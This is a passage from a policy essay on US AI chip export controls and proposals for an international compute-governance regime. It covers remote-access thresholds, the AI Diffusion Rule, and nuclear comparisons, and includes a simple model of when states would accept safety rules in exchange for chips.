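According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the same measure of chip speed that BIS used for the H200. An H100 scores 15,840, so the limit is about 757 of them. This limit is easier to apply than one on total operations, because providers can count chips without estimating utilisation. But it doesn't restrict how long the chips are used, so a patient developer could stay within it and still train a capable model. At 30% utilisation, 757 H100s would need about 14 years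 to perform 10^26 operations, but only ten months to perform the 5.8 × 10^24 that Epoch AI estimates Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5.

BIS tried to prevent structuring by counting linked data centres together. Morrison Foerster explains that this covers sites networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. A customer that rented 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies might still get around this, although training one model across them would be slower and harder.

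Like Egan and Heim's scheme, the rule has a quantity threshold, avoids a complete ban, and requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers. Egan and Heim wanted to restrict only Entity List companies at first, whereas BIS requires a licence for large-scale service to any company based in China. BIS also has little interest in their wider aim of finding out who is developing frontier models. An unknown developer from France or Brazil could rent 50,000 chips without triggering the new remote-access requirement.

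The requirement exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that online shops use to suggest products. This exemption will be difficult to police because a provider must know whether a Chinese retailer is using its chips for recommendations or to train a language model. Egan and Heim had warned that providers can collect statements about a customer's purpose but struggle to verify them.

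BIS also began requiring licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. A reliable registry or location checks would let BIS concentrate on the buyers whose chips went missing. It has neither, so it treats whole countries as suspect. Sastry and colleagues criticised export controls for this kind of bluntness.

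The new remote-access restrictions cover data centres overseas. A Chinese company that rents chips from a data centre in Virginia therefore appears to fall outside them, even though Egan and Heim wanted the checks to begin with American cloud companies.

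## From national controls to an international regime

US chip controls work mainly by denial, withholding chips from a country or firm because of who it is. Conditional access would instead supply chips to any country or firm that accepts stated rules, and to no others. Denial can slow a rival down, but it gives outside governments no reason to regulate AI, as conditional access would.

Several co-authors of *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* have proposed ways to move from denial towards conditional access. Nobody sets out the argument in exactly these steps, but it depends on four claims:

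1. A few states control the supply of AI chips.
2. Those states can agree to supply only countries that follow safety rules.
3. Other states will prefer following the rules to making their own chips.
4. Someone can check that they do follow them.

The claim about control of supply is the best supported of these. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, estimates that the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks an agreement would need the active participation of only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

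### Proposals for a regime

Egan and Heim make the mildest proposal, which is for other countries to adopt customer checks like the American ones. Otherwise, customers who dislike the checks could move to a provider abroad. The United States would start with diplomacy, especially with Japan and the European countries, which host about a quarter of the world's data centres. Later, an intergovernmental body would share information and align standards, as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does for money laundering. The G7 set up the FATF in 1989. Its members write the FATF's 40 recommendations into their own laws, and it publishes a list of countries with weak safeguards so that banks elsewhere can treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. Egan and Heim mention withholding American chips as the ultimate means of enforcement, but they expect the scheme to work best with goodwill.

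*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country would need suitable laws and the ability to enforce them, such as a licensing system for models trained with more than 10^24 operations. Members would penalize uncertified countries by refusing to import products containing AI from them, and could also refuse to export chips to them. Aviation already works this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration can stop a country's airlines from operating in the United States if the country falls short of international safety standards.

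Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Punishing a rule-breaker is costly, so each state would rather leave it to others. But if every member has already written the restrictions into law, they apply unless someone acts to remove them. Such a demanding agreement would be harder to launch, however, and could collapse if one large market left. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary for GovAI, Trager, Kreps and Harack argue that a few major players could start the organisation and let the trade incentives attract the rest.

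Belfield proposes two institutions modeled on ones from nuclear policy. An International AI Agency, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would develop safeguards and monitor whether countries followed them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), members would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state without certified regulation. A state could regain access by complying. Belfield expects countries that regulate AI to support the agreement because they would not want a "compute haven" to undercut their rules, much as a tax haven undercuts taxes.

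O'Keefe's scheme combines safety regulation and export controls with benefit-sharing. The states that gain most from AI would share the benefits with other members, especially poorer ones, by offering cash, computing capacity or cheap access to models. A state that broke the rules could lose its membership and its access to the hardware and software. O'Keefe warns that a state might collect shared chips and model weights, then leave and keep them. Lending computing time would reduce that risk, since the provider can cut it off.

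Sastry and colleagues also describe, without recommending, some ways for states to share control of compute. In one, governments would jointly buy most of the leading chips at market prices and release them gradually from a compute reserve. If a six-monthly review found AI advancing too quickly, for example, the reserve might fill half of each order and hold back the rest for at least another six months. States would have to join if the reserve were the only source of advanced chips. But the reserve would need a lot of money, its stored chips would lose value, and its managers would have sweeping power over a whole industry.

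States could also pool their money in a joint AI project, sometimes called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. Rivals could increase their contributions in steps. The more each one contributed, the less likely it would be to have a secret project of the same size. A more speculative idea is multiparty control, in which chips would run a very large training job only after several parties had signed it cryptographically. Some nuclear weapons have a similar lock that requires more than one authorised person. Multiparty control would stop one government from acting alone, but it would also let any party with a veto block useful work.

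### The comparison with uranium

Sastry and colleagues examine the nuclear comparison in an appendix. Uranium has to be mined and enriched before it can be used in a bomb, just as chips have to be made and used for training before there is a model. Both processes are slow and expensive, which gives inspectors a chance to notice them.

Much of nuclear control consists of keeping records of who produces nuclear material, where it goes and how its owners use it. Officials check those records with serial numbers, remote monitoring and inspections. A chip registry would track and verify compute in the same way. Some steps in making AI chips have only one supplier, while each of the dual-use goods overseen by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield adds that chips are hard to stockpile because better ones soon replace them.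 Enriched uranium, by contrast, stays useful for decades.

Chips are harder to monitor than uranium because they are not radioactive. Instruments at a port can detect uranium, and inspectors can use its radiation to check the records, but they have no equivalent for a shipment of chips.

The ease of copying a model is a more serious difference. Downloaded model weights are a finished product, whereas a stolen bomb design still requires uranium. Chip controls therefore have to work before the weights get out, and open models are only months behind the leading closed ones. Sastry and colleagues think nuclear controls probably deserve some credit for the slow spread of nuclear weapons and the absence of nuclear terrorism, but acknowledge that these controls developed over decades and through crises. The IAEA agreed its model terms for inspections in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its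 founding. If an AI regime took as long, many generations of models would be released before it was in place.

Compliance is hardest to check when the developer is a government. O'Keefe thinks Chips for Peace would work best if private companies did most frontier development, because states may be lenient with their own projects and national champions. Trager and colleagues leave military AI out of their scheme, so a country could earn a certificate while its army trained a model that worried other countries. National laws often exempt military AI too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds exemptions across its sample like the EU AI Act's, which excludes purely military and national-security systems.

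### When would a state join?

A simple illustration shows what the claim about other states' preferences requires. Suppose imported chips are worth *V* to a state, compliance costs *C*, and the state could achieve *A* without imports. If compliance guarantees access and refusal rules it out, the state joins when

*V* − *C* > *A*

With invented values of *V* = 100, *C* = 20 and *A* = 50, in billions of dollars a year, joining is worth 80 and staying out is worth 50, so the state joins. If decoupling leads domestic chipmakers to improve until *A* = 90, the state does better by staying out, even though the rules and the imported chips haven't changed. A reliable supply of smuggled chips would also raise *A*.

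In practice, a state may comply and still not get chips, or get them without complying. Let *p* be its chance of access if it complies and *q* its chance if it does not, and assume it falls back on *A* whenever it fails to get imports. Complying is then worth *pV* + (1 − *p*)*A* − *C*, and refusing is worth *qV* + (1 − *q*)*A*. The state joins when

(*p* − *q*)(*V* − *A*) > *C*

With the original numbers, a rival benefits from complying only if compliance raises its chance of access by more than 40 percentage points. If the supplier will refuse the rival whatever it does, *p* and *q* are both zero, and the rival would lose 20 by complying and gain nothing. If anyone can buy chips, both are one, and the rival again has no reason to comply.

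US export controls largely bar Chinese firms from buying the most powerful American chips, and certification might not change that. Trager and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that certification would probably be necessary for chip exports but not sufficient, because existing controls also depend on other factors. China could therefore have no reason to seek a certificate, even if the United States built an excellent certification system.

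Suppliers can also change the other terms. O'Keefe's benefit-sharing would help offset *C*. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends helping other countries get valuable AI applications so that they want less frontier compute of their own. It would be harder to persuade states to accept a stricter regime. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using export controls, production limits and modified chips to prevent all training runs above a threshold, so a state with frontier ambitions would have to give them up.

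The illustration leaves out the value a state places on safety itself. A government that already fears dangerous AI might want the rules even without the chips, and Belfield considers this the most important reason for states to join. This reason is also the hardest to predict, because it depends on how frightened governments become.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States came closest to a worldwide system of tiered access with the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the rule put countries into three groups. Close allies faced almost no restrictions. The existing bans on China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo continued. Most of the world was in a middle group, with these limits:

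- A company could receive about 1,700 H100s a year, or the equivalent in other chips, without a licence.
- A country could receive up to 50,000 H100-equivalents from 2025 to 2027, or twice as many if its government signed an agreement with the United States.
- Data-centre companies could exceed these caps if they met strict security standards and reporting rules. American companies also had to keep most of their advanced chips in the United States.
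- Even approved companies could not build the very largest data centres in much of the world.

The country cap allowed serious AI development. A cluster of 50,000 H100s running at 30% utilisation could perform 10^26 operations in about 78 days.

The conditions concerned security more than AI safety. Under BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), buyers using the exemption for allies had to certify, for example, that they would get permission before passing the chips to companies from outside the allied group or using them to train the most powerful models for such companies. Neither these certifications nor the conditions the Carnegie Endowment describes required anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities. The rule did require strong protection for the weights of the most powerful models, which would make theft and misuse less likely, but a country could have met that requirement without regulating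 its own AI developers.

Allies including India and Israel objected to being left out of the top tier, which also excluded Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. Turkel's *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls* reports that US critics, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, considered the system unrealistic and unenforceable. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the rule did not mention any way for a country to move into the top tier, a defect that matters more for an international regime than these objections. A government could negotiate a higher cap, but the rule listed no reforms that would earn it full access.

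The rule's incentives were never tested. According to BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources*, exporters had 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year to comply with three of the security guidelines. In May 2025, as the 120 days ran out, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised to rescind and replace it, as described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

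The episode is therefore little evidence of whether countries would accept safety rules in exchange for chips, since nobody offered them that deal. But it weakens the claim that supplier states can agree on lasting terms. The United States could not keep its own terms in place for more than four months, even before negotiating with Taiwan or the Netherlands. A government that expects the next president to change the rules will assume a low *p*, and may prefer to invest in its own chips.

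The Carnegie Endowment also warned that without a general framework, the United States would have to chase smugglers from one region to the next, perhaps as far as Latin America. BIS's November 2026 licence requirements for four South-East Asian countries and Brazil fit that prediction.

### Do unilateral controls help or hinder cooperation?

China's government has long opposed the American approach. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it condemned exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. In July 2025, it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Beijing could easily see a chip agreement led by the United States as a renamed version of the existing controls.

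China has still taken part in international talks on AI safety, and Belfield describes its participation in the early AI summits as productive. He supports building on the chip controls, but he expects an International AI Agency to begin with American allies and without China, partly because China objects to those controls. He therefore accepts that the controls make it harder to include the second most important country.

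Belfield replies that the controls already exist and have strong support from both American parties, so critics should compare his proposed Secure Chips Agreement with current policy. The controls he wrote about gave China no way to earn access to advanced chips, while the agreement would give it access if it could show that it was complying. His answer is good only if the United States would sell its best chips to a compliant China. The US conditions for H200 sales in 2026 included no safety tests of models.

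Controls may also give the United States something to trade. O'Keefe argues that the allies can set rules only because they lead in chips, and that if China succeeds in building its own supply chain, Chips for Peace would be "seriously weakened unless China was admitted". The United States therefore has reason to make any trade of chip access for safety rules while China still wants the chips.

Poorer countries have a different objection, which is about fairness. Critics of the NPT say it unfairly divides states into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not, and Belfield accepts that a chip agreement could face the same criticism. Sastry and colleagues note that poorer states tend to have less capacity to enforce regulations. A regime that sends chips only to well-regulated countries would therefore exclude many poor ones, even if its founders didn't intend this.

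Supporters propose practical help. The organisation that Trager and colleagues propose could monitor companies for states that lack their own inspectors, and *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) recommends helping countries meet the standards so that they can access advanced AI. Sastry and colleagues suggest reserving some existing computing capacity for poorer countries at subsidised prices. These measures would cost money, and O'Keefe acknowledges that some people in poorer countries feel similar programmes under nuclear agreements fell short of their promises.

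An international regime could also concentrate power. Sastry and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, centralising AI in one organisation could help an oppressive government monopolise it. Trager and colleagues would give independent experts and states without frontier AI places on the governing board. But they also discuss weighted votes and permanent seats for powerful states, which might not join otherwise. Stronger protections against US power would give the United States less reason to submit to the board.

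However, the United States cannot set the terms entirely alone, because even its current controls depend on other countries. The Carnegie Endowment warns that if the United States restricted chip sales to close allies, Japan and the Netherlands might refuse to tighten their controls on chipmaking equipment, or might even lift them. Chinese chipmakers could then catch up rapidly.
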